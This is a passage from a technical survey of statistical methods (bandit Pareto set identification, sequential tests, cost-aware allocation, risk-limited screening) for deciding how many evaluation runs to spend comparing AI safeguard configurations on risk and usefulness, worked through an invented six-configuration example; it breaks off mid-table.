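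This suits the near-tie between C and E much better. With $\varepsilon_2=0.01$, the evaluator can drop E once the intervals show that C belongs to the set and that E's advantage over C, if any, is less than 0.01 on both scores. If the observed rates equal the true ones, this takes about 49,000 pairs each of C and E, a quarter of the number needed for the exact answer. F must stay because its failure rate is 0.02 below C's. The only correct report is therefore A, B, C and F, the same set as before. The evaluator gives up only the claim that E is certainly dominated.

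Allowing such omissions reduced the number of runs by up to 86% in Kone and colleagues' random problems with five candidates and two objectives, while the reported sets still contained over 90% of the true members. They prove only that the second tolerance does not increase the worst-case limit, which doesn't explain this reduction.

The third goal, finding at most $k$ members, saves the most runs. On the random problems where the nearly exact set took 150,844 runs, finding one member took 811 and finding two took 39,530. However, APE stops once it has confirmed $k$ members, and the first it can confirm are those with the clearest leads. In the example, a developer who asked for two would probably get A and B and not learn about C.

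All three goals use the same tolerance for every objective. Kone and colleagues say that separate tolerances would be easy to add, but they could only prove a limit that depends on the smallest one. An evaluator who tolerates 0.03 on failure and only 0.005 on risk would get a guarantee as expensive as if 0.005 applied to both. (*Constrained* versions of the problem, such as the one that Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, study, add a minimum performance on each objective.)

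### Indifference zones and sequential tests in simulation

Simulation researchers instead use an indifference zone like Bechhofer's to get a guarantee. A standard tool is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses after every observation and stops when the evidence for one over the other is strong enough.

To compare C and E on risk, an evaluator could test the hypothesis that C is safer by 0.01 against the hypothesis that E is safer by 0.01. For a 5% error probability, the test stops when the data are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. If C is safer by 0.01, this takes about 2,500 risk runs of each on average, while Bechhofer's formula, which fixes the number of runs in advance, requires about 5,100. If the two rates are equal, the test takes about 4,100 runs of each and is equally likely to select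 either.

APE needed 199,000, but the two guarantees differ. The sequential test limits the error only when the difference is at least 0.01, while APE's limit holds at any difference. The sequential test's 2,500 also covers only one comparison. Dividing the 5% error limit among all 30 comparisons in the example (15 pairs of configurations on two scores) would raise it to about 6,000. The sequential test also uses the actual variance of the results, while APE's limit is based on the largest variance possible for pass-or-fail results.

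Andradóttir and Lee (2021), in *Pareto set estimation with guaranteed probability of correct selection*, offer three versions of the guarantee for whole Pareto sets. The procedure can keep all the desirable candidates, eliminate all the undesirable ones, or do both. An evaluator who mainly fears wrongly including a candidate could choose the second. The procedure also covers correlated observations, such as those that arise when every candidate gets the same random inputs or tasks.

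For a single objective, Hong and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of guarantee. A guarantee of *correct selection* applies only if the best candidate leads all others by at least the indifference amount. A guarantee of *good selection* always applies, and limits the chance of choosing a candidate that is worse than the best by more than that amount. Researchers have found procedures that guarantee correct selection but not good selection. With an indifference amount of 0.02, C and E are too close for a guarantee of correct selection to apply, so an evaluator with a list like this one needs a guarantee of good selection.

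### Fixed budgets: setting aside the clearest case

With fixed confidence, nobody knows in advance how many runs the procedure will take, and it may take more than the evaluation budget allows. Fixed-budget algorithms set the number of runs at the start. In *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2024) introduced Empirical Gap Elimination (EGE), a method that gives what they describe as the first fixed-budget algorithms for Pareto set identification with a proven error bound.

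In each round, EGE runs all the remaining configurations equally often, estimates their gaps from the data so far, and sets aside those with the largest gaps, because their status is clearest. Of these, it accepts the ones in the current estimated Pareto set and rejects the others. This leaves more runs for the configurations that are harder to classify.

The two versions differ in how quickly they shorten the list. EGE-SR ("successive rejects") sets aside one configuration per round. For $K$ candidates and a budget of $T$, each remaining candidate has had

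$$n_r=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\overline{\log}K}\cdot\frac{T-K}{K+1-r}\right\rceil,\qquad \overline{\log}K=\frac12+\sum_{i=2}^K\frac1i,$$

runs by the end of round $r$. With six configurations, 3,000 pairs and observed rates equal to the true ones, EGE-SR proceeds like this:

| Round | Pairs per remaining configuration | Set aside | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | A | accepted |
| 2 | 308 | D | rejected |
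| 3 | 384 | B | accepted |
| 4 | 512 | F | accepted |
| 5 | 768 | E | rejected |
| End | 768 | C (last one left) | accepted |

In the last round, C and E have the same estimated gap because both gaps measure C's lead over E. EGE breaks ties by keeping the apparent member and setting aside the other. Without this rule, EGE might set C aside first and then accept E as the last configuration left. Kone and colleagues call the rule crucial to their proof.

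This schedule takes runs from A, B and D and gives them to C and E. That raises the probability that C beats E on both observed rates to 0.61, from 0.54 with 500 pairs for each configuration. F has had 512 pairs when EGE-SR accepts it, so the chance that C falsely excludes it hardly changes.

EGE-SH ("sequential halving") divides the budget equally among rounds and sets aside about half the remaining configurations in each. In the example, it would decide on three of the six configurations after only 166 pairs each, and the last two would get 999 pairs each.

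### What the error bound is worth

To bound the error of EGE-SR, sort the gaps from smallest to largest and let $H_2$ be the largest value of $i/\Delta_{(i)}^2$, where $\Delta_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest gap. In the example, $H_2$ is $2/0.01^2=20{,}000$. If the results have noise of size $\sigma$, the misclassification probability with $d$ objectives is at most

$$2(K-1)^2\,|\mathcal P|\,d\,\exp\left(-\frac{T-K}{144\,\sigma^2H_2\,\overline{\log}K}\right).$$

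For six configurations and 3,000 pairs of pass-or-fail results, this comes to about 399. It drops to 5% at 12.6 million pairs.

The corresponding figure is 15.9 million for equal allocation and 36.6 million for EGE-SH, so by this measure halving would be worse than equal allocation. But in experiments that repeated each test 4,000 times, both versions of EGE made far fewer errors than equal allocation, and neither was consistently better than the other. The tests included the vaccine data with a budget of 2,500 measurements, a choice among 206 hardware designs with a budget of 5,000, and several artificial problems.

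In one artificial problem with 200 candidates, Kone and colleagues set the budget $T$ equal to $H$, and the proven bound on EGE-SR's error probability is over two million. They also prove that on some problems no algorithm's error probability can fall faster than exponentially in $T/H$. This confirms the form of the bound, but the constants in the two exponents differ by a factor in the hundreds, so an evaluator can't use the theory to work out how many runs are needed.

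A fixed-budget version of APE competed well with EGE when tuned with the true value of $H$, which no evaluator has. It failed badly when it estimated $H$ from the data instead. EGE needs only the budget, so it is the more practical choice, even though its formal guarantee is vacuous at any realistic number of runs.

A later paper, *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025), combines gap-based elimination with information shared between candidates. If every candidate's true scores are linear functions of $h$ known features, the number of runs depends on only the $h$ smallest gaps. That could help with hundreds of combinations of a few safeguard settings, provided that the rates change linearly with those settings. There is little to gain with six configurations, two of which account for most of the difficulty.

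### Guaranteed and actual run counts

For the invented example with a 5% error probability, the numbers of pairs differ by a factor of several hundred:

| Basis of the number | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any fixed-confidence procedure | 24,000 |
| Track-and-Stop with its simplified threshold | 49,000 |
| APE with its proven intervals | about 500,000 |
| Worst-case limit for APE | 6.0 million |
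| Error bound for EGE-SR | 12.6 million |

The second and third rows assume that the observed rates equal the true ones, and the second also assumes the best shares from the start. Even the first row would cost far more than anyone could spend on a simulated network attack, at roughly $1,000 per attempt. For short question-and-answer tests, 49,000 pairs is affordable.

Part of the tenfold difference between Track-and-Stop and APE comes from Track-and-Stop's threshold, which is nearly four times lower. The rest comes from different assumptions about the noise.

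APE and EGE assume that results are *sub-Gaussian*, which means that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Pass-or-fail results satisfy this with $\sigma=1/2$ whatever the true rate, so the guarantee needs no pilot estimate of the variance and still holds if a configuration happens to have no dangerous runs at the start. However, the procedures treat every result as if its variance were 0.25. For a risk rate near 0.10, the true variance is about 0.09, so they use about 2.7 times as many runs as they would with the right value.

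Like most simulation procedures, Track-and-Stop assumes that results are normally distributed. Crepon and colleagues' version also assumes known variances and independent objectives. Normality is a reasonable assumption for an average over thousands of runs at a rate of 0.10, but a poor one for an average over a few dozen runs at a rate of 0.02.

The bandit guarantees also require a configuration's runs to be independent, but a typical AI evaluation violates this by running every task several times. With five runs of each task and a correlation of 0.5 between them, APE's intervals would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7, and the proof of the 5% limit would no longer apply. An evaluator can restore the guarantee by using a new task for each run or by treating the average of each task's five runs as one result.

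## Pass-or-fail results and separate tests for risk and usefulness

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that one run gives both scores and that the scores are normally distributed. When an evaluator measures risk with simulated attacks and usefulness with office work, each run passes or fails and belongs to only one test, so six configurations need twelve run counts instead of six. Zhao and colleagues designed a procedure for such data, motivated by problems like drug discovery, where separate experiments show whether a molecule binds to its targets.

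### The decay rate for two pass-or-fail rates

Suppose configuration $i$ has a true rate $q_i$ on some test and gets a share $\alpha_i$ of $n$ runs. The chance that its observed rate lands near some other value $x$ falls roughly like $e^{-\alpha_i n I_i(x)}$, where

$$I_i(x)=x\ln\frac{x}{q_i}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-q_i}.$$

This is zero at $x=q_i$ and grows as $x$ moves away. For $i$ and a rival $l$ to come out in the wrong order, their observed rates have to meet or cross. The likeliest meeting point is the $x$ that minimizes $\alpha_iI_i(x)+\alpha_lI_l(x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

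$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=w\ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}+(1-w)\ln\frac{q_l}{1-q_l},\qquad w=\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i+\alpha_l},$$

so the log-odds at the meeting point are the average of the two configurations' log-odds, weighted by their runs. Substituting this $x$ back in gives the decay rate that Zhao and colleagues use:

$$G=-(\alpha_i+\alpha_l)\ln\left[q_i^{\,w}q_l^{\,1-w}+(1-q_i)^w(1-q_l)^{1-w}\right].$$

If both configurations get the same number of runs, the rate per run of each is

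$$-2\ln\left[\sqrt{q_iq_l}+\sqrt{(1-q_i)(1-q_l)}\right].$$

For C and E on risk (failure rates 0.10 and 0.11), the meeting point is about 0.105 and the rate is $-2\ln(\sqrt{0.011}+\sqrt{0.801})\approx0.00027$. On usefulness (failure rates 0.20 and 0.22), the rate is about 0.00060. Evidence that C is more useful than E therefore builds up more than twice as fast as evidence that C is safer.

### Wrong on every test or wrong on one

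C truly dominates E, but noise can cause two kinds of error. E can appear to dominate C, which requires E to look at least as good as C on both tests. Because the tests are separate, the probabilities of the two wrong orders multiply and their decay rates add to $0.00027+0.00060=0.00087$. E can also appear not to be dominated by C, which requires a wrong order on only one test. After many runs, nearly all of the probability of this second error comes from the likelier of the two wrong orders, so its decay rate is the smaller one, 0.00027.

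Zhao and colleagues prove this in general. The decay rate for a false exclusion is a sum over the tests, and the rate for escaping one rival depends only on the weakest test. A test on which the rival is truly ahead adds nothing to the sum. For example, C is much safer than F, so the decay rate for C falsely excluding F comes only from F's advantage on usefulness and is about 0.00065.

For false inclusions, Zhao and colleagues count only the rival that is hardest to escape, so they maximize a lower bound $z$ on the decay rate of the misclassification probability. The bound must satisfy

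$$z\le\sum_k G_k(i,l),\qquad z\le\max_{l}\,\min_k G_k(j,l)$$

for every Pareto configuration $i$ with every rival $l$, and for every dominated configuration $j$, where $k$ runs over the tests.

The bound is too pessimistic for D. D's hardest rival is C, and the weakest comparison with C, on risk, has a rate of 0.00102. But D must also appear to beat B on some objective, most easily usefulness, and that adds 0.00049. The phantom-point method for two objectives, which is exact, gives the sum, 0.0015. Liu, Gao and Lee (2017), in *A Multi-Objective Perspective on Robust Ranking and Selection*, had earlier allocated runs to each design and objective by maximizing an upper bound instead. That bound adds up the rates for all rivals, as if the same noisy result could never make a design appear to beat two of them. For D, it gives 0.0018.

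These are the decay rates for the main mistakes, per run of each configuration on each test:

| Mistake | Wrong order needed | Decay rate |
|---|---|---|
| E included | E looks safer than C | 0.00027 |
| E included | E looks more useful than C | 0.00060 |
| F excluded | C looks more useful than F | 0.00065 |
| C excluded | E looks better than C on both tests | 0.00087 |
| D included | D looks safer than C and more useful than B | 0.0015 |
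| B excluded | C looks safer than B | 0.0055 |
| A excluded | B looks safer than A | 0.011 |

### The three stages of MOCBA-B

Zhao and colleagues' sequential procedure, MOCBA-B, has three stages:

1. Give every configuration the same number of runs on every test.
2. Find the mistake with the lowest estimated decay rate. Give the two configurations involved one more run on every test, update the estimates and repeat until the budget for this stage is used up.
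3. Continue in the same way, but if the mistake is a false inclusion, run the two configurations only on the test where the comparison is weakest.

The procedure waits until the last stage to choose between tests because early estimates are too noisy to show which test is the weak one. Even then, it runs both tests when the most likely mistake is a false exclusion. This wastes half the runs for C and F, because the risk test adds nothing to their decay rate. An evaluator could easily change the rule to skip the risk test in such cases.

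Zhao and colleagues tested MOCBA-B on four problems, each with ten designs, five pass-or-fail objectives and five designs in the Pareto set. The true rates were random numbers between 0 and 1 in one problem, and between 0 and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, or 0.5 and 1 in the others. Of the 15,000 runs, 1,000 went to the first stage (20 for each design on each objective), 10,000 to the second and 4,000 to the third. Over 10,000 repetitions, MOCBA-B found the Pareto set much more often than equal allocation on all four problems. It did about as well as an allocation calculated from the true rates, and better throughout on the problem with rates below 0.5.

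That last result can happen because the shares calculated from the true rates maximize a bound on the long-run decay rate, not the accuracy after 15,000 runs. A bigger gap in the evidence is that equal allocation was the only competitor that didn't use the true rates, so the tests don't show whether the pass-or-fail formula improves on ordinary MOCBA or how much the choice between tests in the third stage contributes. Zhao and colleagues also have no proof that MOCBA-B converges to the right set, and they acknowledge that estimating the decay rates from observed averages may not give the most efficient allocation.

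### The best shares for each test

With two objectives, an evaluator can combine the pass-or-fail formula with phantom points and calculate the best long-run shares exactly. For the invented example, if every run costs the same, they are:

| Configuration | Risk test | Usefulness test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| B | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| C | 28% | 15% |
| D | 4% | 0.3% |
| E | 29% | 11% |
| F | 0.1% | 10% |
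| Total | 63% | 37% |

F needs few risk runs because its risk rate is clearly high, but a tenth of the budget goes to testing its usefulness. Almost all of D's runs test risk. A procedure that always runs the two tests in pairs can't give either configuration more runs of one test than the other.

With these shares, an evaluator would need about 35,000 single runs to reduce the probability of the most likely mistakes to about 1%. The best paired allocation needs 50,000 runs (25,000 pairs), so separate tests require about 30% fewer runs.

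### The next 1,200 runs

Suppose each configuration has had 200 runs on each test, the observed rates equal the true ones, and the evaluator can do 1,200 more runs. The evidence against each mistake is its decay rate multiplied by 200. This comes to 0.053 against E looking safer than C, 0.12 against E looking more useful than C, and 0.13 against C excluding F.

The rule strengthens the weakest comparison, so the first runs are risk runs of C and E. After about 250 more of each, the comparison on risk is as strong as the one on usefulness, so the rule then divides the runs between the two tests. In the whole batch, C and E get about 480 risk runs each. C also gets about 120 usefulness runs, E gets 80 and F gets 40, and A, B and D get no runs of either kind.

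The table compares this batch with two simpler ones.

| Batch | C beats E on both tests | C wrongly excludes F |
|---|---|---|
| No new runs | 0.43 | 0.305 |
| 100 runs of each configuration on each test | 0.48 | 0.265 |
| Strengthen the weakest comparison | 0.53 | 0.275 |
| 400 usefulness runs each of C, E and F | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The batch based on decay rates is the best of these at excluding E, but it does little to protect F. The evaluator would make fewer errors on average by running only usefulness tests, the opposite of what the decay rates suggest.

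After 200 runs, the comparison on risk is still so close to a coin toss that a few hundred more runs would improve it less than they would improve the comparisons on usefulness, where the gaps are wider. For C and E alone, a risk run becomes more valuable than a usefulness run only after each configuration has had about 860 runs on each test.

An evaluator with a few hundred runs per configuration should therefore compare candidate batches directly, as in the table, and use the decay rates only for larger budgets.

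### What the normal approximation gets wrong

For close comparisons, the normal formula gives nearly the same results as the pass-or-fail formula. For C and E on risk, their decay rates match to three digits. HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, summarizes a study that estimates only the mean and variance of each candidate's results and identifies the problems on which assuming normality does little harm. *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms* (2018) reports that OCBA also has a reputation for working well on data that aren't normal.

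The normal approximation is less accurate for low rates and small samples, as Gao and Gao (2016) also point out. Suppose the evaluator knows B's risk rate of 0.06 almost exactly but has only 100 risk runs of A, whose true rate is 0.02. If six or more of those runs are dangerous, A looks no safer than B, and the evaluator wrongly excludes A because of B. The normal approximation puts the chance of this at 0.2%, but the exact figure is 1.5%. Counts of rare events are skewed, so a safe configuration with few runs looks dangerous more often than the normal approximation predicts.

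C also dominates E on the observed rates when the two have the same number of dangerous runs and C has fewer failures. With 200 runs on each test, C's chance of excluding E rises from 0.43 to about 0.46 when these ties are counted.

### A pilot with no dangerous runs

Like MOCBA, the pass-or-fail formula can neglect a configuration that had no dangerous runs in its pilot. If $q_i=0$, the formula reduces to $-\alpha_l\ln(1-q_l)$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha_i$, so further runs of configuration $i$ appear worthless.

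With 20 pilot runs each, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests, there is about a 27% chance that at least one of C, D and E shows no dangerous behavior. Suppose E shows none and C's observed rate is 0.10. The estimated decay rate for C and E on risk is then 0.105, about 400 times the true value, so the procedure moves on to other comparisons.

One remedy is a prior, which amounts to adding a few imaginary runs. Adding half a dangerous run and half a safe one changes E's estimate from 0 to $0.5/21\approx0.024$. A stronger remedy is to calculate the allocation from an upper confidence bound. After $n$ runs with no dangerous outcome, the 95% upper bound is

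$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n,$$

which is 0.139 for 20 runs. The last column of the table shows how many usefulness runs C and F would each need before their comparison was as strong as the one between C and E on risk appears to be.

| Treatment of E's 0 out of 20 | Rate used for E | Apparent decay rate against C | Runs each of C and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | 0.105 | 3,240 |
| Prior | 0.024 | 0.028 | 860 |
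| Upper bound | 0.139 | 0.0037 | 110 |

The prior fixes the zero variance, but E still gets too few runs for a long time because the estimate remains far too low. With the upper bound, E starts getting runs again much sooner. The bound should only guide the allocation, since reporting it as the estimated risk would penalize configurations for having had few runs.

Another safeguard is a minimum number of runs that grows with the budget. Kanarios, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification*, ensure that every candidate has had on the order of $\sqrt t$ runs after $t$ runs in total. With 2,400 runs, that is roughly 50 for each configuration on each test. The elimination procedure of Xue and colleagues avoids the problem by giving all remaining configurations equal numbers of runs, whatever their estimated variances. It can still accept E too early if E's pilot results are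 good by chance.

### Rates near one in a thousand

When both rates are small, the decay rate per run of each configuration is approximately

$$\left(\sqrt{q_i}-\sqrt{q_l}\right)^2.$$

If both rates fall by a factor of 100, so does the decay rate. Telling a rate of 0.001 from 0.002 therefore takes over 100 times as many runs as telling 0.10 from 0.20. Bechhofer's formula gives about 8,100 runs of each configuration for a 5% error probability and 16,200 for 1%. Telling 0.001 from 0.0015 with a 5% error probability takes 27,000 runs of each.

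Small samples usually contain no dangerous runs. If two configurations produce dangerous runs at rates of 0.001 and 0.002, both will show none in 200 runs each about 55% of the time. They are then tied on risk, and whichever has the lower observed failure rate appears to dominate the other. A developer could discard the safer configuration because the risk test was too short to show a difference.

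Even showing with 95% confidence that one configuration's rate of dangerous outcomes is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 runs with no such outcome. That is feasible for short prompts but would cost about $3 million at $1,000 per simulated attack. With expensive tests, an evaluator can't realistically rank configurations by such rare behavior. If several configurations produce no dangerous outcomes, the evaluator should report an upper bound on each one's rate instead of treating them as equally safe.

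### When risk runs cost more

If runs differ in cost, the evaluator should compare how much each test adds per dollar. Kanarios and colleagues analyze this for choosing a single best candidate. Their lower bound on total cost divides each candidate's share of the spending by its cost per run. For two candidates with equal variances, the best number of runs for each is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per run, so a candidate that costs four times as much gets half as many runs.

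In an example with three candidates whose runs cost 1, 0.1 and 0.01, a procedure that ignores cost gives them 46%, 46% and 8% of the runs. The procedure that accounts for cost gives them 23%, 72% and 5%. If only the first two candidates were compared, the square-root rule would reduce the cost of the comparison by about a fifth.

The price difference between risk and usefulness tests, by contrast, doesn't change how the rule splits risk runs between C and E, because a risk run costs the same for both. Cheaper usefulness runs can't replace those risk runs in the long term either, because C has to beat E on both tests. A higher price for risk runs therefore raises the cost of finding the exact answer but leaves most of the allocation unchanged.

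D is the exception because there are two ways to exclude it. Showing that C is safer than D with a 1% error probability takes about 1,600 risk runs of D, on top of the 10,000 that C needs anyway. Showing that B is more useful than D takes about 11,000 usefulness runs, divided between B and D. The second method uses fewer resources if a risk run requires more than about seven times the resources of a usefulness run.

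Prices also affect which runs to buy first. Suppose a risk run costs $10, a usefulness run costs $1, and the evaluator has $12,000 after the first 200 runs on each test. Spending it all on risk runs of C and E buys 600 of each and raises the chance that C beats E on both tests from 0.43 to 0.51. Spending it all on usefulness runs of C, E and F buys 4,000 of each, raises that chance to 0.62, and cuts the chance that C wrongly excludes F from 0.305 to 0.01.

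After that, more usefulness runs would help very little. C would look more useful than E 99% of the time but safer only 63% of the time, so any further money should go to the risk test. A rule that divides benefit by cost switches to the risk test automatically, provided its lookahead is long enough for the risk runs to show any benefit.

### Recent work on unequal costs

None of the recent methods quite fits this problem. *Learning with a Budget* (2026) limits the total cost instead of the number of runs, but it handles only a single score. Xue and colleagues consider several scores, but each run returns all of them, and its cost depends only on the configuration. On school mathematics, their configurations averaged between 122 and 146 tokens per run, which helps explain why accounting for cost helped so little.

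Other methods let the evaluator measure each objective or constraint separately while searching a large space of designs. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) studies cases in which one objective or constraint costs five times as much to evaluate as the others. In one test, its method identified a constraint as redundant and then evaluated it much less often, just as an evaluator could stop doing risk runs for F. *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* (2026) describes existing methods as too specialized to transfer easily to problems where objectives, constraints and costs all interact.

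Renganathan and Bachman (2026), in *Learning What to Evaluate*, argue that measuring scores separately can help even when each measurement takes the same resources. If two scores are correlated across designs, measuring one gives information about the other. Their method measures this dependence with the *total correlation*, which for two normally distributed scores with correlation $\rho$ is $-\frac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$. When the total correlation exceeds a threshold, the method evaluates only the scores that are most informative about the rest. In their tests, it did better than methods that always evaluate every score and earlier methods that evaluate scores separately.

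For AI configurations, this would mean using cheap usefulness runs to predict risk. The relation between safety and helpfulness in the training study described earlier ($R^2=0.77$) might be strong enough to help, but the near-zero correlation across Al Hasan and Biswas's 21 models would not be. Even an $R^2$ of 0.77 leaves almost a quarter of the variance in safety unexplained, which is far too much to separate C from E. The prediction would also be least reliable for a configuration that is unusually dangerous for its level of usefulness, so it still needs its own risk runs.

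## Using a risk limit or stated preferences instead of the whole Pareto set

In the invented example, every procedure described so far uses most of its runs to determine whether C dominates E. A developer who would never accept a risk rate of 0.10 doesn't need to know this, because they would deploy neither configuration.

Still, there is a good argument for finding the whole Pareto set. Nobody has to say how much usefulness would make up for a given amount of harm, and a cautious developer and a reckless one can both find their best choice in the same set. The set also remains useful if a developer's preferences change. If a configuration meets a risk limit, anything that dominates it is no riskier, so it meets the limit too. The undominated choices under any risk limit are therefore the members of the Pareto set that meet it. For a limit of 0.08 these are A and B, and for a limit of 0.105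 they are A, B and C.

The argument against finding the whole Pareto set is that it may exclude very few configurations. Four of the six are in it, including F, which many developers would reject in favor of C. Yet the best allocation for separate tests uses a tenth of all runs to measure F's usefulness. *Few-for-Many Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Pareto set can become large when there are more objectives, which makes it harder to find and to choose from.

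### Finding the best configurations within a risk limit

Call a configuration *feasible* if its true risk rate is within the limit. The obvious plan is to test which configurations are feasible and then look for the Pareto set among those. The 2025 paper by Kone and colleagues shows that this plan can waste an unlimited number of runs, and proposes an algorithm, e-cAPE, that settles both questions together:

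1. Run every configuration once.
2. Using the observed rates, find the Pareto set among the configurations that appear feasible. This is the provisional answer.
3. Look at each configuration outside the provisional answer. Its case is closed if the confidence intervals show that it exceeds the limit, or that another configuration dominates it. The dominating configuration doesn't have to be proven feasible yet, but the data must not have ruled it out.
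4. If any of these cases is open, choose the configuration with the weakest evidence. If all are closed, turn to the provisional answer, where each member must be shown to meet the limit and to be undominated by the other members. Choose the member with the weakest evidence.
5. Run the chosen configuration and the rival that comes closest to dominating it, leaving out rivals already shown to be infeasible. Go back to step 2.
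6. Stop when no case is open.

The algorithm reports the Pareto set among the feasible configurations and a reason for every rejection, "too risky" or "dominated". If both reasons are true, either will do, and this freedom is where the savings come from. Let $\eta_i$ be the distance between configuration $i$'s risk rate and the limit, and $\Delta_i$ its gap in the sense of the elimination algorithms. Apart from constants for the noise, the number of runs grows with

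$$\sum_{i\in O}\max\left(\frac1{\Delta_i^2},\frac1{\eta_i^2}\right)+\sum_{i\in S}\frac1{\Delta_i^2}+\sum_{i\in I}\frac1{\eta_i^2},$$

where $O$ is the correct answer, $S$ the configurations rejected as dominated and $I$ those rejected as too risky. The algorithm's cost depends on whichever valid division into $S$ and $I$ makes this sum smallest. The two-stage plan has to pay $1/\eta_i^2$ for every configuration before it compares any of them.

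At a limit of 0.08, the two plans hardly differ in the example, with sums of about 7,400 for e-cAPE and 8,300 for the two-stage plan. At a limit of 0.105, the sums are 55,700 and 87,000, and E accounts for most of the difference. The two-stage plan requires showing that E's risk rate of 0.11 exceeds the limit, a margin of 0.005. For e-cAPE, showing that C dominates E is enough, and the smaller margin there is 0.01.

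An elimination algorithm in the style of Auer and colleagues has a different weakness. It rejects a dominated configuration only after confirming that the dominating one is feasible. If one configuration dominates all the others and lies close to the risk limit, the algorithm keeps evaluating every configuration until it confirms that the dominating one is feasible.

Kone and colleagues tested e-cAPE on three artificial problems with three objectives, allowing a 10% error probability. The table shows the average number of runs over 500 repetitions.

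| Shape of the feasible region | e-cAPE | Two-stage plan | Equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 2,679 | 4,886 | 12,156 |
| Cube | 19,034 | 59,841 | 56,184 |
| Ordered scores | 4,313 | 7,183 | 11,895 |

Equal allocation used e-cAPE's stopping rule here, and on the cube it beat the two-stage plan, so part of the advantage over that plan comes from the stopping rule. All the methods used somewhat narrower intervals than the proofs require, but errors were still negligible.

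The researchers also simulated a trial of the arthritis drug secukinumab, with four doses and a placebo, in which a dose had to be at least 40% effective and at least 40% non-toxic. The 75 mg dose was close to the feasibility boundary, so the two-stage plan used many runs to decide which side it was on, while e-cAPE could rule it out because the 150 mg dose was feasible and better.

With the limit at 0.105, e-cAPE would reject E as "dominated" by C without establishing whether E is too risky. If the developer later withdrew C, E would have to be reconsidered. Evaluators who want reasons for rejections also need a procedure designed to give them. In one test with five candidates, a second algorithm from the same paper, which aims only to find the correct set, did so in all 250 repetitions. But when the researchers inferred reasons from its estimates, at least one reason was wrong 39% of the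 time.

### Limits of 0.08 and 0.105 in the example

The next table shows roughly how many runs each deciding comparison would need for a 1% chance of error, if the evaluator knew the true rates and divided the runs accordingly. The numbers in the first six rows are risk runs.

| Configuration | Whole Pareto set | Limit 0.08 | Limit 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 90 | 180 |
| B | 300 | 760 | 300 |
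| C | 9,800 | 1,220 | 19,500 |
| D | 1,400 | 360 | 1,500 |
| E | 10,200 | 590 | 7,100 |
| F | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| All usefulness runs | 13,000 | 330 | 9,400 |
| Total | 35,000 | 3,400 | 38,000 |

With the risk limit at 0.08, C and E don't need to be compared, because both are too risky. Most of the runs go to B, which is 0.02 below the limit, and C, which is 0.02 above it. Only A and B need runs to measure usefulness. The task takes a tenth of the runs needed to find the full Pareto set.

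A limit of 0.105 saves nothing. Showing that a configuration with risk rate $p$ is below a limit $L$ takes about

$$n=\frac{2.326^2\,p(1-p)}{(L-p)^2}$$

risk runs for a 1% error. The limit is an exact number with no noise of its own, so this is about half what each of two configurations needs when they differ by the same amount. But C is only 0.005 below the limit, and that takes 19,500 runs. If C's rate were 0.104, it would take about 500,000.

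A configuration just under the risk limit takes many evaluations because its risk must be distinguished from the limit. One just over the limit can be rejected without that comparison if a feasible configuration dominates it, as C dominates E. If none does, it takes as many evaluations as one just under. A configuration under the limit that belongs in the answer must be shown to be both safe enough and undominated, and the harder of the two determines how many evaluations it needs.

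If the evaluator wrongly rejects C, the developer has to fall back on B, whose failure rate is 8 points higher. This error matters more than confusing C with E, which makes a difference of only a point or two on each score. Strengthening C's safeguards may take less work than continuing to test it. A version with a risk rate of 0.08 would need only about 640 risk runs to clear a limit of 0.105, although it would be a new configuration and would have to start both tests from zero.

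### Screening for acceptability

Often the runs have already been done, and the evaluator only wants to know which configurations the data rule out. *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (Zhao and Eckman, 2026) presents a general method for this. The method puts a confidence interval around every score of every candidate, then keeps each candidate that would be acceptable under at least one set of true scores within those intervals.

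To find the Pareto set, the method has to check only one case for each candidate, in which the candidate has the most favorable value in each of its intervals and every rival has the least favorable value in each of its own. If a rival still dominates the candidate, the method drops the candidate. To find the most useful configuration within a risk limit, the method drops a candidate if its lowest plausible risk rate exceeds the limit. It also drops a candidate that is clearly less useful than another whose highest plausible risk rate is within the limit.

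Suppose each configuration in the example has had 500 runs on each test, and the observed rates equal the true ones. At 95% confidence, the Pareto screen drops no configurations. The screen for the most useful configuration under a risk limit of 0.08 drops D and F. It keeps B, the correct choice, but also keeps A, C and E, although C and E are over the limit.

Zhao and Eckman tested their screens on 1,001 ways to divide waiting space in a queueing system, with 50 runs of each. The aim was to find the lowest idle time subject to a limit on waiting time. Their three versions kept between 51 and 58 candidates on average and retained the best candidate in all 1,000 repetitions. An adapted version of an earlier resampling method kept only 12, but dropped the best candidate more than 900 times.

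The guarantee covers only the mistake of dropping an acceptable candidate, so a screen that keeps every candidate satisfies it. The chance of keeping an unacceptable candidate should fall as runs accumulate, but the method sets no limit on it at any given sample size. This makes sense for a preliminary step that shortens a list before closer testing. If the method were used as a release test for dangerous capabilities, it would protect the developer from losing a good configuration but give the public no corresponding guarantee against the release of an unacceptable one.

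### Passing an unsafe configuration and rejecting a safe one

Whether a rule favors caution depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt. After 500 risk runs, an observed rate has to differ from the limit of 0.08 by about 0.02 to be clearly above or below it at the 95% level. An evaluator could pass every configuration whose observed rate is below 0.08. A lenient evaluator could pass everything that isn't clearly above the limit, which means an observed rate of up to 0.10, and a strict one only what is clearly below it, at 0.06 or less. These are the chances of passing:

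| Configuration | True risk rate | Observed rate below limit | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
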